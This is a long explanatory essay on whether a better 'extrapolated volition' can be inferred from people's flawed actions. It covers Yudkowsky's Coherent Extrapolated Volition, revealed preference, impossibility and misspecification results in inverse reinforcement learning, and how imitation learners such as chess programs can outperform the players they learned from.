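# Can a better volition be extrapolated from a record of greedy and stupid actions?

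## What does it mean to extrapolate a volition from what people have done?

To extrapolate a person's volition is to work out what that person would want under better conditions, such as knowing the relevant facts or having more time to think. Philosophers call this replacement of actual wants with improved ones idealisation, and several theories of ethics rely on it in their accounts of what is good for a person or what is right. They do so because people ask for things that harm them and take things at other people's expense, and a helper who gave everyone what they asked for would add to both kinds of harm.

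The idea took on a more practical form in writing about artificial intelligence. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) asked what people should have a superintelligence do, meaning a machine far more capable than any human. He proposed that it begin by acting on whatever humanity's extrapolated volitions agree on. Most writers call this proposal CEV, after the essay's title. Yudkowsky wrote the essay for the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He thought that designing a goal framework that would not wipe out humanity by default was harder than choosing a good task for the machine.

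### Fred and the two boxes

Yudkowsky introduces volition with an example. Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B, and a friend who wants to help him knows this. Fred's decision is what he actually chooses or asks for, which is box A. His volition is what he would want under specified better conditions. In this case the condition is knowing where the diamond is, so his volition is box B.

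The friend could advise Fred to change his mind, open both boxes, hand over box B, quietly move the diamond, or let Fred take the wrong box and learn from it. So knowing Fred's volition does not determine what the friend should do. But the friend cannot comfortably hand over box A and consider the matter settled, and Yudkowsky explains why in four ways. Fred will be disappointed. He will predictably look back and wish he had chosen differently. He wanted the box with the diamond, and box A was only his guess. And if he had known where the diamond was, he would have chosen box B.

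All four tests lead to the same box, which is probably why the example is so persuasive, but in other cases they can give different answers. Someone may be happier believing a comforting falsehood than they would be with the truth they would have chosen to hear, and people can learn to look back without regret on almost anything. CEV relies mostly on what Fred would choose, with predicted regret as a check.

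Most people do something like this every day. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement of the proposal, gives the example of a friend who asks for orange juice when the refrigerator holds only lemonade, so you bring lemonade. To do this, you change one belief in your model of your friend's mind and predict what they would then ask for.

In the diamond story, the friend already knows that Fred wants a diamond, so the story leaves out the step of inferring his aim from his actions. Suppose instead that the friend had only Fred's record, in the narrow sense of his observed actions. (More broadly, the record is whatever evidence about people a procedure has to work with.) The record would show only that Fred asked for box A. He would have done the same if he liked the colour of the box and cared nothing for diamonds.

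Yudkowsky then makes the example harder by turning Fred into a hunter-gatherer and asking what code he would want in a safe artificial intelligence. Fred has never heard of such a thing. To answer, he would need years of education, new skills, and answers to moral questions he does not yet know how to ask. He could develop in different ways and end up writing different programs, and today's Fred might not recognise any of these future selves. Even so, some of his present wishes are relevant. For example, though he may not know what a paperclip is, he would not want anyone to build a machine that turned the solar system into paperclips.

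Inferring Fred's volition from evidence about him requires a rule, or extrapolating procedure. Yudkowsky calls it "the dynamic" and admits he cannot yet write it down. In his description, the machine takes information about Fred's brain and the world, does "something complicated", and returns an interpretation of what Fred wants. He adds that the name doesn't guarantee the result, since a programmer could give the same name to a process that modeled Fred replaced by a potted plant and decoded the waving of the leaves.

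### Stupid actions and greedy ones

People who despair of the human record usually complain that people have acted stupidly and greedily. A stupid action fails to serve the agent's own aims, whether through false belief, poor reasoning or weak self-control. A greedy action benefits the agent but leaves others worse off in a way the critic thinks unjustified. The diamond example deals only with stupidity. Fred's request for box A is stupid in this sense, though nobody would blame him for it.

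In a second version of the story, the diamond belongs to Fred's neighbour. Fred knows this, knows that the diamond is in box B, asks for box B and gets it. He wanted that box, knew what was in it, is not disappointed and will not wish he had chosen otherwise, so none of the four reasons for correcting his earlier request applies. Even if something is wrong here, better information about the boxes would not have changed what Fred asked for.

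So a procedure can remove every stupid action from a record and leave the greed in place. It might even make things worse, since a thief who reasons better can steal more. Fred's own aims are enough to show that his first request was a mistake, but calling the second one greedy requires a standard he may not share. Yudkowsky's reply to those who think humanity is rotten is that their picture of something nicer also came from a human mind.

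In practice the two kinds of fault overlap, and some bad conduct rests on error. Arbital gives the example of someone who wants revenge on the Capulets but drops the plan after a long talk about what revenge does to civilisations. Another person campaigns to outlaw green shoes, believing that he acts out of pure goodness, but reconsiders when he sees a printout of his own bitterness towards the people who wear them. How much greed would disappear in this way is a question about human psychology that can't be settled by definition.

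But much of it might remain. A fuller text of the same article, on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for research on AI safety, includes a scenario in which 90% of people are selfish at the core. Any reasonable extrapolation would have them endorse a world where they have rights but may create artificial people and hurt them. In that scenario the procedure works properly, and the problem is what these people want.

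### Two meanings of "extrapolate"

In statistics, to extrapolate is to continue a series past its last observation. For conduct, that means finding the trend in what people have done and extending it. On this reading, a trader who has used false weights at every market for ten years will use them at the next. A record of greedy and stupid actions yields more greed and stupidity, unless the record shows improvement.

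The record may show moral progress. Yudkowsky thinks that humanity's moral ideas have improved greatly over the last few thousand years, and he points out that segregated buses are within living memory. But we can't tell from a trend alone which changes were improvements. Arbital rejects the idea of asking a machine to predict what civilisations would think a thousand years from now, because the machine's own actions would affect the answer. And if the machine did nothing, people might by then have accidentally blissed themselves out while trying to modify their own brains. To count a change as progress, the procedure needs a criterion, such as whether the change came from learning new facts or hearing more arguments.

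Extrapolating can also mean predicting what a particular mind would want after specified changes. Conduct is then evidence about the mind. The trader's false weights may show that he is greedy, that he is terrified of debt, or that everyone at that market cheats and he would be ruined if he did not. Three traders with these different motives could have the same record, but they may well end up wanting different things if each were told more or given a year to think.

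Christian Rovner, an early reader whose questions appear at the end of the 2004 paper, asked whether the idea was to treat the volitions of current and historical humans as a data set and look for trends to extend. Yudkowsky answered that he was thinking of a model of each individual mind, detailed enough to predict the effect of changes such as knowing more. The model would approximate what would happen if someone actually made the changes, such as inserting new knowledge, having a person sit and think for a year, or seeing what their opinions were after fifty more years of growing up. He wanted to frame the question so that estimating the answer would be a matter of simple fact. He also allowed that much of the detail might not matter. For a few emergency measures on which almost everyone would agree, even very crude modelling from very little information might get some things right.

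"Coherent Extrapolated Volition" starts from a person's mind rather than a history of their behaviour. It supposes that the machine might have a complete readout of the person's brain state, or at least an approximate model of their mind. Nobody has such a readout, so anyone who starts from what people have done must first infer their minds from their actions, and then ask how those minds would change.

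### What CEV asks for

In what he calls poetic terms, Yudkowsky describes CEV as our wish under four changed conditions. It is what we would want if we:

- "knew more", as when Fred learns where the diamond is and asks for box B;
- "thought faster", which also covers thinking better, as when someone planning to fetch a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks would, given another week, see and prefer a simple way to do it;
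- "were more the people we wished we were", so that desires a person would rather not have count for less;
- "had grown up farther together", so that the model has people develop in one another's company, with the social influences that make them kinder, and not alone in a padded cell.

Knowledge and thought are remedies for stupid actions. If greed or malice survives them, the only other parts of the proposal that could deal with it are the wish to be a better person and the effect of growing up among others. In Yudkowsky's main example, Fred has decided to kill Steve, and says that Steve hurts people and needs to be stopped. A look inside Fred's mind shows that he hates Steve and that his stated reason is a rationalisation. But Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes one day to hate nobody. When Fred is modelled with less hatred, he is horrified at his earlier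 self. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition does not include killing Steve.

The case depends on a higher-order desire, which is a desire about one's own desires. Fred wishes to be free of hatred, and the procedure follows that wish. Without such a wish, this part of the procedure would have nothing to follow. The case also depends on looking inside Fred's mind, since an observer with only the outward record would see only a plan to kill a man and a speech about protecting the public.

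The remaining clauses concern how to combine people's wishes and how to revise the procedure. The machine should act where wishes converge and reinforce one another, and leave options open where they do not. It should respect people's own views about which of their desires ought to count, and it may rewrite or replace the procedure if the extrapolated volitions favour that. The strength and clarity of a preference count as well as the number of people who hold it, so a weak and confused preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and clear one held by 10%. LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* quotes Yudkowsky saying that "coherent" means the machine should act only on the parts that do cohere, though readers have often taken the word as a prediction that everyone's volitions will agree. In Arbital's example, nearly everyone might want not to be turned into paperclips,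 while people disagree about pizza toppings, which the machine should leave alone.

### Spread, muddle and distance

How far should anyone trust an extrapolation? Yudkowsky proposes three quantities, which he calls ad hoc and expects to replace.

Spread is the degree to which an extrapolated volition is unpredictable, as when the best available forecast is a 30% chance that you will want a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when you would not want the banana if you got it but would complain if you were denied it. Distance starts from your actual decision, called ground zero, and measures how difficult it would be to explain the volition to your present self and how firm the steps leading to it were. At short distance, you would readily agree once you heard the explanation. At medium distance, you would need long education and argument before the conclusion looked obvious. At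 long distance, your present self would find the volition incomprehensible.

Choosing box B is a short distance from Fred, and sparing Steve is a medium one. Yudkowsky suspects that this difference comes partly from human habits. If people routinely edited their own minds, he thinks, Fred's regret over Steve would seem as ordinary as his regret over the diamond.

These quantities limit what the machine may do. Where spread and muddle are high, an early system should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down in an orderly way rather than guess. As distance grows, the case for doing something weakens faster than the case for preventing something. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our unimaginably remote future selves will place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive can follow. Yudkowsky says this is a poor reason to fill people's lives with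 cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes.

For human helpers he sets a much tighter limit. A friend should go no further than Fred would readily agree to, and if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the friend should accept his decision. People are bad at extrapolating one another's volitions, and they are too fond of interfering in other people's lives for those people's own good.

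### Where the proposal stands now

Yudkowsky presented this as work in progress. He said the essay was obsolete within two days because he had conflated CEV as a starting procedure for finding out what humanity wants with CEV as a pleasant arrangement to live under. He therefore demoted some of his rules about agreement and influence, and said he might scrap the whole idea in 2005.

In *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), Yudkowsky still insisted that programmers should not impress their personal values on a machine, and should have it work from the "possible reflective equilibria of the whole human species". (A person reaches reflective equilibrium when their principles and their particular judgements no longer conflict.) The Arbital article limits CEV to extremely advanced systems that their builders are extremely confident they can align, and excludes the first such system anyone builds.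 In a signed addition from 2023, prompted by Thomas Cederborg's objection to one way of bargaining between volitions, Yudkowsky wrote that CEV probably was not a good thing for unenhanced humans to attempt at all.

His more recent position, written with Nate Soares, appears in *Aligned to whom?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They call CEV "our own stab" at the question of whose values a superintelligence should serve. They would include all living humans because that is the obvious default on which people who disagree could settle, and they grant that the approach may be wrong. Mostly they regard the subject as a distraction while nobody can reliably give a superintelligence any particular goal. He still likes the idea of CEV but would not want anyone to try it today.

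The philosophical problem remains whether or not anyone ever builds the machine, and it leaves three issues to settle. The first is how the derivation could work when the evidence is mostly conduct, which mixes what people want with the mistakes they make in pursuing it. The second is whether the result would belong to the people it describes or to the designer who chose the rule. The third is a decision about where the procedure should start, meaning whose minds it covers and what evidence about them it may use.

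## Can what people want be read off from their actions alone?

Economists already have a method for inferring what people want from their actions. Under the theory of revealed preference, which Paul Samuelson developed in the mid-twentieth century, someone who takes one thing when they could have had another shows that they prefer the one they took. The theory assumes that people choose rationally, so it treats whatever they do as the best available way of getting what they want.

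Inferring what people want from their actions has a solid mathematical basis when their choices are consistent. Yudkowsky (2004) points out in *Collective Volition*, a mailing-list post from June of that year, that the original theory of expected utility also deduced wants from decisions. Expected utility is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Any set of decisions that obeys certain axioms of consistency can be summarised as the pursuit of some expected utility. Yudkowsky adds that human beings do not work this way.

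Revealed preference theory treats every greedy or stupid action as evidence of what the person wanted. By this account, Fred preferred box A because he asked for it, the trader with the false weights wanted to cheat, and a shopper who fell for a manipulative advert wanted the product. Mistakes show up only as inconsistencies between choices. If someone takes tea over coffee in the morning and coffee over tea in the afternoon, an economist can say that the two choices are inconsistent, but not which one was wrong. Someone who is foolish in the same way every day shows no mistake by this standard. A helper who aimed to satisfy revealed preferences would therefore give people more of what they already do, probably more efficiently.

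Gabriel (2020) argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* that nobody can work out what an AI ought to do just by studying people's choices, however many there are, because people could be mistaken in what they do and in what they believe. Even so, a careful observer might achieve the more modest goal of accounting for the flaws in people's choices and inferring what they want.

### Ninety coins out of a hundred

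Suppose a person has 100 coins, keeps 90 and sends 10 to a stranger. An observer wants to know how much the person cares about the stranger. The observer assumes that the benefit of money grows with the logarithm of the amount, so that each extra coin matters less than the last. If the person keeps x coins and gives the stranger's benefit a weight of w against their own, they maximise

ln(x) + w ln(100 − x).

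The best choice is to keep x = 100/(1 + w) coins, where the person's gain from keeping one more coin (1/x) equals the stranger's weighted loss (w/(100 − x)).

On a selfish reading, the person cares about the stranger one-ninth as much as about themselves (w = 1/9), and 90 coins is exactly what they want to keep.

If the person is instead mistaken, w is 1, so they care about themselves and the stranger equally, but they believe the gift has only a 1/9 chance of arriving. A lost gift does the stranger no good, whatever its size. The person therefore multiplies the stranger's benefit by 1/9 and again keeps 90.

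On an impulsive reading, the person endorses a weight of 1 on their own gain and knows that the gift will arrive, but at the moment of choice an impulse raises that weight to 9. They then maximise 9 ln(x) + ln(100 − x), which also gives x = 90.

| Reading | Endorsed weight on the stranger | Fault | Coins kept | Coins kept without the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 1/9 | none | 90 | 90 |
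| Mistaken | 1 | believes the gift arrives one time in nine | 90 | 50 |
| Impulsive | 1 | impulse multiplies own gain by nine | 90 | 50 |

Other readings fit besides these three. If an impulse multiplies the person's own gain by k, any combination in which k is nine times w predicts 90 coins. Someone with w = 9 and k = 81 would keep only 10 coins on a calm day. Someone with w = 1/99 and k = 1/11 would prefer to keep 99, but gave away ten on a generous impulse. The observer learns only the ratio of k to w, so the corrected answer could lie anywhere between 0 and 100.

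More observations would help test whether the person is mistaken about delivery. If the person hands the coins over face to face, delivery is no longer in doubt, and someone who cares about both equally should keep 50. Economists sometimes infer beliefs from actions in a similar way when they can assume they know the person's aim.

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a server in a game who earns a reward of 1 for winning and 0 otherwise. An analyst who knows this reward, and places some restrictions on what the server might believe, can estimate the server's beliefs. Without such assumptions, an analyst cannot infer reward, beliefs and patience together from choices alone.

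The way the person divides coins can't show whether the selfish reading or the impulsive one is right. The expression 9 ln(x) + ln(100 − x) is nine times ln(x) + (1/9) ln(100 − x), so both readings predict the same split of any sum. The observer could wait for a day when the impulse is weak and see the person keep 50. But a defender of the selfish reading can reply that the person was in a generous mood that day and wanted something different, so the two sides would still disagree about which day was the lapse.

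### A planner and a reward

The same problem arises in inverse reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that infers an agent's goals from its behaviour. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) relates this field to revealed preference, since both try to infer preferences from behaviour. The observer starts with a policy, a complete rule for what the agent does in each situation, and looks for a reward function, which scores what happens by how much the agent wants it.

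Even a flawless agent's actions don't fully reveal what it wants. Doubling every reward doesn't change which actions are best, and neither does adding a bonus for entering a situation and subtracting it, suitably discounted, on leaving. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that an observer who knows the environment and how an expert discounts the future can still infer the reward from the expert's behaviour only up to adjustments of the second kind.

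Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a worse ambiguity, which arises when the observer does not know how rational the agent is. More observation need not resolve it. If the agent is perfectly rational, they say, watching it in enough different environments can resolve much of the ambiguity other than rescaling, which is harmless.

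They split behaviour into a reward function and a planner. The planner takes a reward function and returns a policy, and it contains all of the person's good sense, biases and blunders. A planner and a reward function are compatible with a person if together they produce what that person does. The observer is then assumed to have perfect knowledge of the person's policy and surroundings, and so can already predict every action and has nothing left to learn by watching.

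Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function whatever, some planner produces that policy from that reward. The proof takes one line: choose the planner that ignores the reward and always returns the policy. So a complete record of actions does not rule out a single reward function. Three compatible pairs show how far apart the candidates can be:

- a perfect planner, with a reward of 1 for doing exactly what the person does and 0 for anything else;
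- a perfectly anti-rational planner, which always picks the worst action, with that reward reversed;
- a planner that runs through the person's behaviour by rote, with a reward of zero for everything.

If the first pair is right, the person who kept 90 coins got exactly what they wanted, and revealed preference is correct. If the anti-rational pair is right, everything that person has done was the opposite of what they wanted, and a helper should undo it. If the rote planner is right, the person wants nothing, so a helper has nothing to help with.

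The paper also uses an existing result about regret, the gap between how well a policy does under a given reward function and how well the best policy would do. Whatever a helper does, its regret under some reward function is at least half of the largest regret possible. Since behaviour rules out no reward function, the helper cannot rule out that one.

The theorem places few conditions on the person or the world. It assumes a finite set of actions and rewards within fixed limits. It describes a person who reacts only to the present situation, but that situation can be defined to include the person's history. Its key assumption is that any planner is allowed. An observer who already knew that people were perfect maximisers, or that they erred in some particular way, would not face this difficulty.

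### Preferring the simplest explanation

Results of this type, known as No Free Lunch theorems, usually cause little trouble in practice. Infinitely many theories fit any set of data, but scientists get by with Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest theory that fits. This rule looks like it should remove a planner that has the person getting everything backwards.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that favoring simplicity does not rule out the three odd pairs. They measure a thing's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Applying the planner to the reward in any compatible pair produces the policy, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. A programmer who has the policy can build any of the odd pairs by adding a few lines of code, so all three are about as simple as a compatible pair can be.

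Then they take whatever pair of wants and planning method a sensible judge would accept and reverse both, so that the person wants the opposite but plans to get as little of it as possible. The two reversals cancel out, and the behaviour is the same. Since reversing both adds almost nothing to the program's length, we cannot use simplicity to distinguish a person's wants from their exact opposites.

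Both results depend on the programming language. One could invent a language in which the sensible pair has a one-character name and every rival takes a million characters, and the argument would fail there. The paper therefore assumes a "reasonable" language, meaning one that expresses operations like reversal briefly, and acknowledges that what makes a language reasonable is an open problem. It also checks some other measures of simplicity. The razor still fails when running time is counted as well as program length, and when only the planner's complexity or only the reward's is limited.

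The last step, that Occam's razor would pass over the sensible pair, is a conjecture. It requires that pair to be clearly more complex than the simplest ones, and the argument for this is only informal. A sensible account of a person has to include the strength of each bias. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what counts as rational also vary between cultures, between people in one culture, and in the same person from one question to the next. Thousands of years of writing on human rationality have not produced a simple rule for separating wants from errors.

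A fair objection to this step is that a long description doesn't prove that a shorter one exists, so the sensible pair might itself be the shortest way to generate what people do. One could construct equally silly pairs in physics, with laws that do nothing and an initial state that lists every event in history, yet few physicists would give up on simplicity because of them. This comparison weakens the conjecture but not the result about reversed wants, which holds even if the sensible pair is the simplest of all.

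In practice nobody would hesitate to reject the reversed pair. Rejecting it requires only the premise that people are at least slightly better than useless at getting what they want. But that premise comes from the observer rather than the actions, and it doesn't decide between the selfish and impulsive readings of the 90 coins, because both satisfy it.

### What unlimited data would leave out

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, reaches a similar conclusion without theorems in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He removes every practical obstacle by giving the machine unlimited computing power and a table showing what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The machine must find "any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that human wants". He considers even this version of the problem wide open.

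Christiano's explanation is that machine learning normally judges a model by its accuracy, which is the wrong test here. A perfectly accurate model of the person with the coins keeps 90. To do better than the person, the machine must discard the right parts of their conduct, and two models can predict that conduct equally well while differing on which parts to discard. So for Christiano the model of error is "the main affair". He expects writing one down to be no easier than writing a complete model of human behaviour.

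He accepts that the method works in narrow domains, where people are nearly rational and a simple account of their errors is nearly right. It may work for driving from one place to another, but he doubts it would work for designing a city. Most conduct that people call greedy falls outside these narrow domains, because it concerns money, power and obligations over many years.

Christiano also considers that there may be no answer to find. If cognitive scientists asked what the human brain is optimising, the most likely principled answer would be something like reproductive success, which is not what anyone meant by the question. Yudkowsky addresses the same difficulty in his post. Since people are not utility maximisers, he proposes asking what extrapolated humanity would decide, and treating what it wants as a special case. This would remove the need to find a reward function hidden in each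 person. One could correct the belief about delivery, run the mind again and see that it keeps 50 coins. But one would still have to say whether the impulse was a disturbance to remove or part of the person making the decision.

### When the model of error is slightly wrong

Researchers usually assume some relation between wants and behaviour, called a behavioural model, and use it to infer what people want from what they do. The common models treat people as optimal, or as optimal with some noise. In the Boltzmann model, for example, a person may choose any option, but the probability of choosing it rises exponentially with how good it is. A single number, the temperature, sets the amount of noise.

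Random noise is a poor description of many human errors. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) makes this criticism of the standard way of training chatbots, in which people compare answers and a program infers a reward from their comparisons. This method treats every departure from the reward as random. Random errors average out over many trials, but if someone keeps 90 coins every time from the same impulse, each trial adds to the apparent evidence that they are selfish.

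*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) examines mathematically how far an inferred reward could be from a person's true reward when the observer is wrong about how that reward produces behaviour. It measures this distance on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the two rewards rank all possible policies in the same order and 0.5 means that they are nearly unrelated.

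They found very little tolerance for error:

- If the observer is wrong by any amount about how steeply the person discounts the future, no guarantee of an error below 0.5 is possible.
- The same holds if the observer is wrong by any amount about how actions lead to outcomes.
- No continuous behavioural model, a class that includes the Boltzmann model, guarantees a good answer when the observed behaviour differs slightly from what the model predicts.

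Small differences in behaviour can matter so much because two people with opposite preferences act almost alike when one is slightly for something and the other slightly against it. An observer can be wrong by any amount about the temperature, which measures how erratically people act, and still get the ranking of their preferences right. Misjudging how erratic people are therefore does little harm, but misjudging what they believe or how patient they are may do a great deal.

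These results concern guarantees, so they describe the worst case among all possible reward functions. In the coin example, a small mistake causes only a small error. If the person thinks delivery is 95% likely while the observer assumes it is certain, the observer will infer a weight of 0.95 where the true weight is 1. The error is small because the example allows only one unknown number in the reward. Skalse and Abate say that restricting the possible rewards might avoid some of their negative results, provided that the true reward is still among them. Their longer paper also reports experiments by Chan and colleagues in 2021, in which wrong behavioural models led to large errors but better models reduced them. The practical prospects are therefore less bleak than the theorems alone would suggest, although Skalse and Abate do not think anyone will ever write an error-free behavioural model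 of people.

Two papers from 2026 extend the difficulty to people whose beliefs or habits are still changing. *From Observation to Intervention* considers users with a bias such as confirmation bias, which one can model as learning more from good news than from bad. A biased user in one environment can behave exactly like an unbiased user in another where the rewards have a different scale, so an observer who only watches cannot tell which user is present. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* considers a person who is still learning to act well and whose average shortfall disappears over time. In general, an observer can discover only which action that person prefers in each situation, not how they rank the others. A procedure for finding someone's volition would need that ranking because it has to evaluate options the person has never taken.

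### Listening, waiting and looking inside

An obvious reply is that we learn what people want from more than their actions. We also ask them, notice what they regret, and might one day examine their brains.

The coins alone cannot show whether the person is selfish or impulsive, but if the person says "I wish I gave half", the impulsive reading looks better. In a comment on *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020), Sammy Martin suggested using approval and action as two channels with different biases. For example, people discount the future more steeply in their actions than in their stated preferences. Whatever is the same in both channels is more likely to be preference, and whatever differs is more likely to be bias. Martin expected that a procedure would still need some labelled examples of bias, but perhaps fewer.

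This assumes that people's statements are roughly sincere. The person may have said "half" only to look generous, in which case what they did with the coins showed what they really wanted. Armstrong notes that speech is itself behaviour, so one of the simplest explanations of everything people say is that they are always rational and use words strategically, as a dishonest politician does. More text doesn't remove the problem. A psychology paper explains biases to readers who already know roughly what a bias is, but a program without that knowledge would learn from it only what psychologists write.

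Regret is more direct evidence about the choice. If the person was selfish, they should feel none. If they were mistaken, they should feel it when they learn that the gifts arrive, and if they were impulsive, they should feel it when the impulse passes. An observer who uses this evidence must assume that the later, calmer view should override the earlier one. That is often reasonable, but a person may also regret a generous gift when the rent is due, and few people would conclude that the generosity was the error. Someone caught cheating may also regret being caught but not the cheating itself.

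Evidence from inside the head reveals more, as Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate with a game of poker. Alice holds a hand that only one unlikely hand of Bob's could beat, but Bob has been betting very confidently. She calls. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and have judged from his confidence that he will. One goal is the exact negative of the other, but both lead her to call. Anyone who could read Alice's mental program would see whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether she calls when she expects to win or to lose.

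This is close to the hypothetical brain readout in CEV, and the theorem does not apply to it because the theorem concerns only behaviour. But it works for Alice because the program's variables have names such as "cards" and "behaviour", and a reader trusts that the names mean what they seem to. Nobody has labelled the parts of a brain in this way. Even if a correct map of the causes of the 90 coins showed a surge of some signal for personal gain, someone would still have to decide whether that signal was a want or an interference with one.

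### Adding premises about error

Each of these kinds of evidence needs a premise about which part of a person to believe. Armstrong and Mindermann call premises about which behaviour is error and which expresses what the person values "normative assumptions", and no amount of observation can establish them. Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that wants are unknowable. People often agree about one another's wants and mistakes, which they could not do without shared assumptions of this kind. The hope is that a few modest assumptions, combined with data, would be enough.

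In Armstrong's optimistic scenario, programmers give a program a few labelled examples, such as "this is a case of bias", "people are at least weakly rational" and "people often fail to think of actions they have never seen". From these the program forms its own categories of preference, belief and bias. If the categories are roughly right, it can start to read psychology papers, novels and encyclopaedias as people do, so a few labels give it access to an enormous amount of evidence.

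In Armstrong's pessimistic version, the labels do not generalise, because wants and biases are not separate kinds of thing in the brain. Anchoring, the effect of irrelevant numbers on what people will pay, is formally very similar to a taste for one flavour over another and unlike racial bias or hindsight bias. Moral feelings about purity use some of the same machinery as disgust. The program would then make large mistakes wherever nobody had supplied labels. Greater intelligence would not help, just as it would not help a program learn to classify pictures from the wrong captions. Armstrong leaves open the empirical question of which version is closer to the truth.

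*Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* explains why prediction cannot settle what people want. An observer who attributes preferences to something in order to predict it can drop them after finding a better way to predict. Someone who wants to know which preferences to satisfy has a different purpose, and the most convenient description for prediction may be useless for it.

For stupid actions, the premises are often easy to accept. Almost everyone would agree that a false belief about delivery is an error, and that correcting it should leave the person's aim unchanged. It is harder to agree on premises about greed. Hoang (2020), in *A Roadmap for End-to-End Robust Alignment*, calls inverse reinforcement learning a promising first step towards inferring human preferences, "assuming we can somehow separate humans' selfish rewards from altruistic ones". The dispute in the coin example is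 about how to make that separation. If impulses that a person disowns when calm count as errors, and this person does disown theirs, the answer is 50. If whatever people do with their own money counts as what they value, the answer is 90. Methods that learn from flawed choices have to adopt some such premise, usually as an explicit model of the error, before they can use the choices. Whether these premises are merely the designer's own values is a separate question.

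## When can flawed choices yield better ones?

Programs have learned to play games well from records of people playing them badly, so a record of stupid actions can sometimes yield better choices than any it contains. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that separating people's errors from their aims requires some assumption about them, and learning from such records works when that assumption happens to be right. Researchers have assumed that people's errors cancel out, that somebody can tell the better attempts from the worse, or that the errors follow a known pattern.

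Designers of programs that simply copy an expert do not usually aim to surpass the expert, according to *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey of such programs.

### Pooling many people's mistakes

Suppose 101 judges vote on a question with two possible answers, and each is right with probability 0.6, independently of the others. The majority is then right about 98% of the time. Each judge is only a little more reliable than a coin toss, but the majority is wrong only if at least 51 judges are wrong at once, which rarely happens when their errors are independent. The Marquis de Condorcet published the theorem behind this result in 1785.

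If each judge is right with probability 0.4, the majority is right only about 2% of the time. Although pooling judgments cancels out errors that vary randomly from judge to judge, these judges all share a bias towards the wrong answer, and pooling makes that answer almost certain to win the vote.

Votes may also be correlated, for instance because the judges all read the same misleading newspaper. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives a standard correction. If any two votes have a correlation of ρ, N judges count for roughly as much as N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, the 101 judges count for about nine, and a majority of nine independent judges would be right only about 73% of the time. Recruiting more judges would barely help, because at that correlation even an unlimited number counts for only ten.

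When there are more than two options, the right answer can win without a majority. *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) cites a result by List and Goodin that the most popular answer can become reliable even if each voter is right less than half the time, as long as each is more likely to pick the right answer than any particular wrong one. This matters in chess, where a player often has dozens of legal moves.

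### Chess programs that outplayed their teachers

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of pooling on chess. They started from about a billion games that people had played on the website Lichess in 2023. They trained one program on games by players rated no higher than 1000, another on games by those rated up to 1300, and a third up to 1500 (stronger players have higher ratings). Each program received only the moves and result of each game as text, without the rules, a view of the board or the players' ratings. Its only task was to predict what came next in the text.

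A program trained this way gives each move a probability, roughly how often players like these would make it. How the program then plays depends on a setting called temperature, a word the last section used for how erratically a person acts. At a temperature of 1, the program makes each move about as often as the players did. Near 0, it almost always makes the most likely move.

If 40% of players find the good move in a position and the rest split evenly among six bad ones, the program plays the good move 40% of the time at temperature 1 and every time near temperature 0. But if 40% find the good move and 45% fall into the same trap, the program falls into the trap every time near temperature 0. A low temperature therefore works like a vote among the players, selecting the most common move whether it is good or bad.

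Zhang and colleagues had each program play 300 games against Stockfish, a chess engine, set to three levels of strength. At a temperature of 0.001, the programs trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500, though elsewhere the paper gives the first a rating of about 1450. Both played better than anyone they had learned from, but the program trained on players rated up to 1500 did not.

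Zhang and colleagues also proved that, in their simplified mathematical setting, a perfect imitator at temperature 1 can't beat its best teacher. Its play is then an average of all the teachers' play, and an average can't be higher than the highest value in it.

In 100 games played by the program trained on the weakest players, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised its estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points per position on average, but by more than five in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players play reasonably well until they blunder at a critical moment, and that different players blunder in different ways.

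Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third program failed because its teachers' play was less varied. They write that a player rated 1000 can be thought of as "a noisy 1500 rated player", but that a player rated 1500 is not a noisy 2000. They measured how much players' moves varied in common positions and found that the variety fell as the rating cap rose. That supports their explanation, but the measure covers only positions that occurred more than 100 times, which leaves out most of the middle of the game. Three programs are also too few to rule out another explanation. The two successful programs stopped at about 1500 as well, so perhaps a program of this size can't learn to play much better than that from text alone.

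They present the result as the removal of errors, and say it gives no evidence that a program could find solutions beyond a human expert's reach. The good move has to appear in the record often enough to win the vote.

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this effect from similar ones. It uses simulated experts with different areas of knowledge to study three ways a program can surpass its sources. The program can average out the experts' errors, follow whichever expert is good at the task, or combine what they know to handle cases that none of them could. The variety of the training data mattered in all three.

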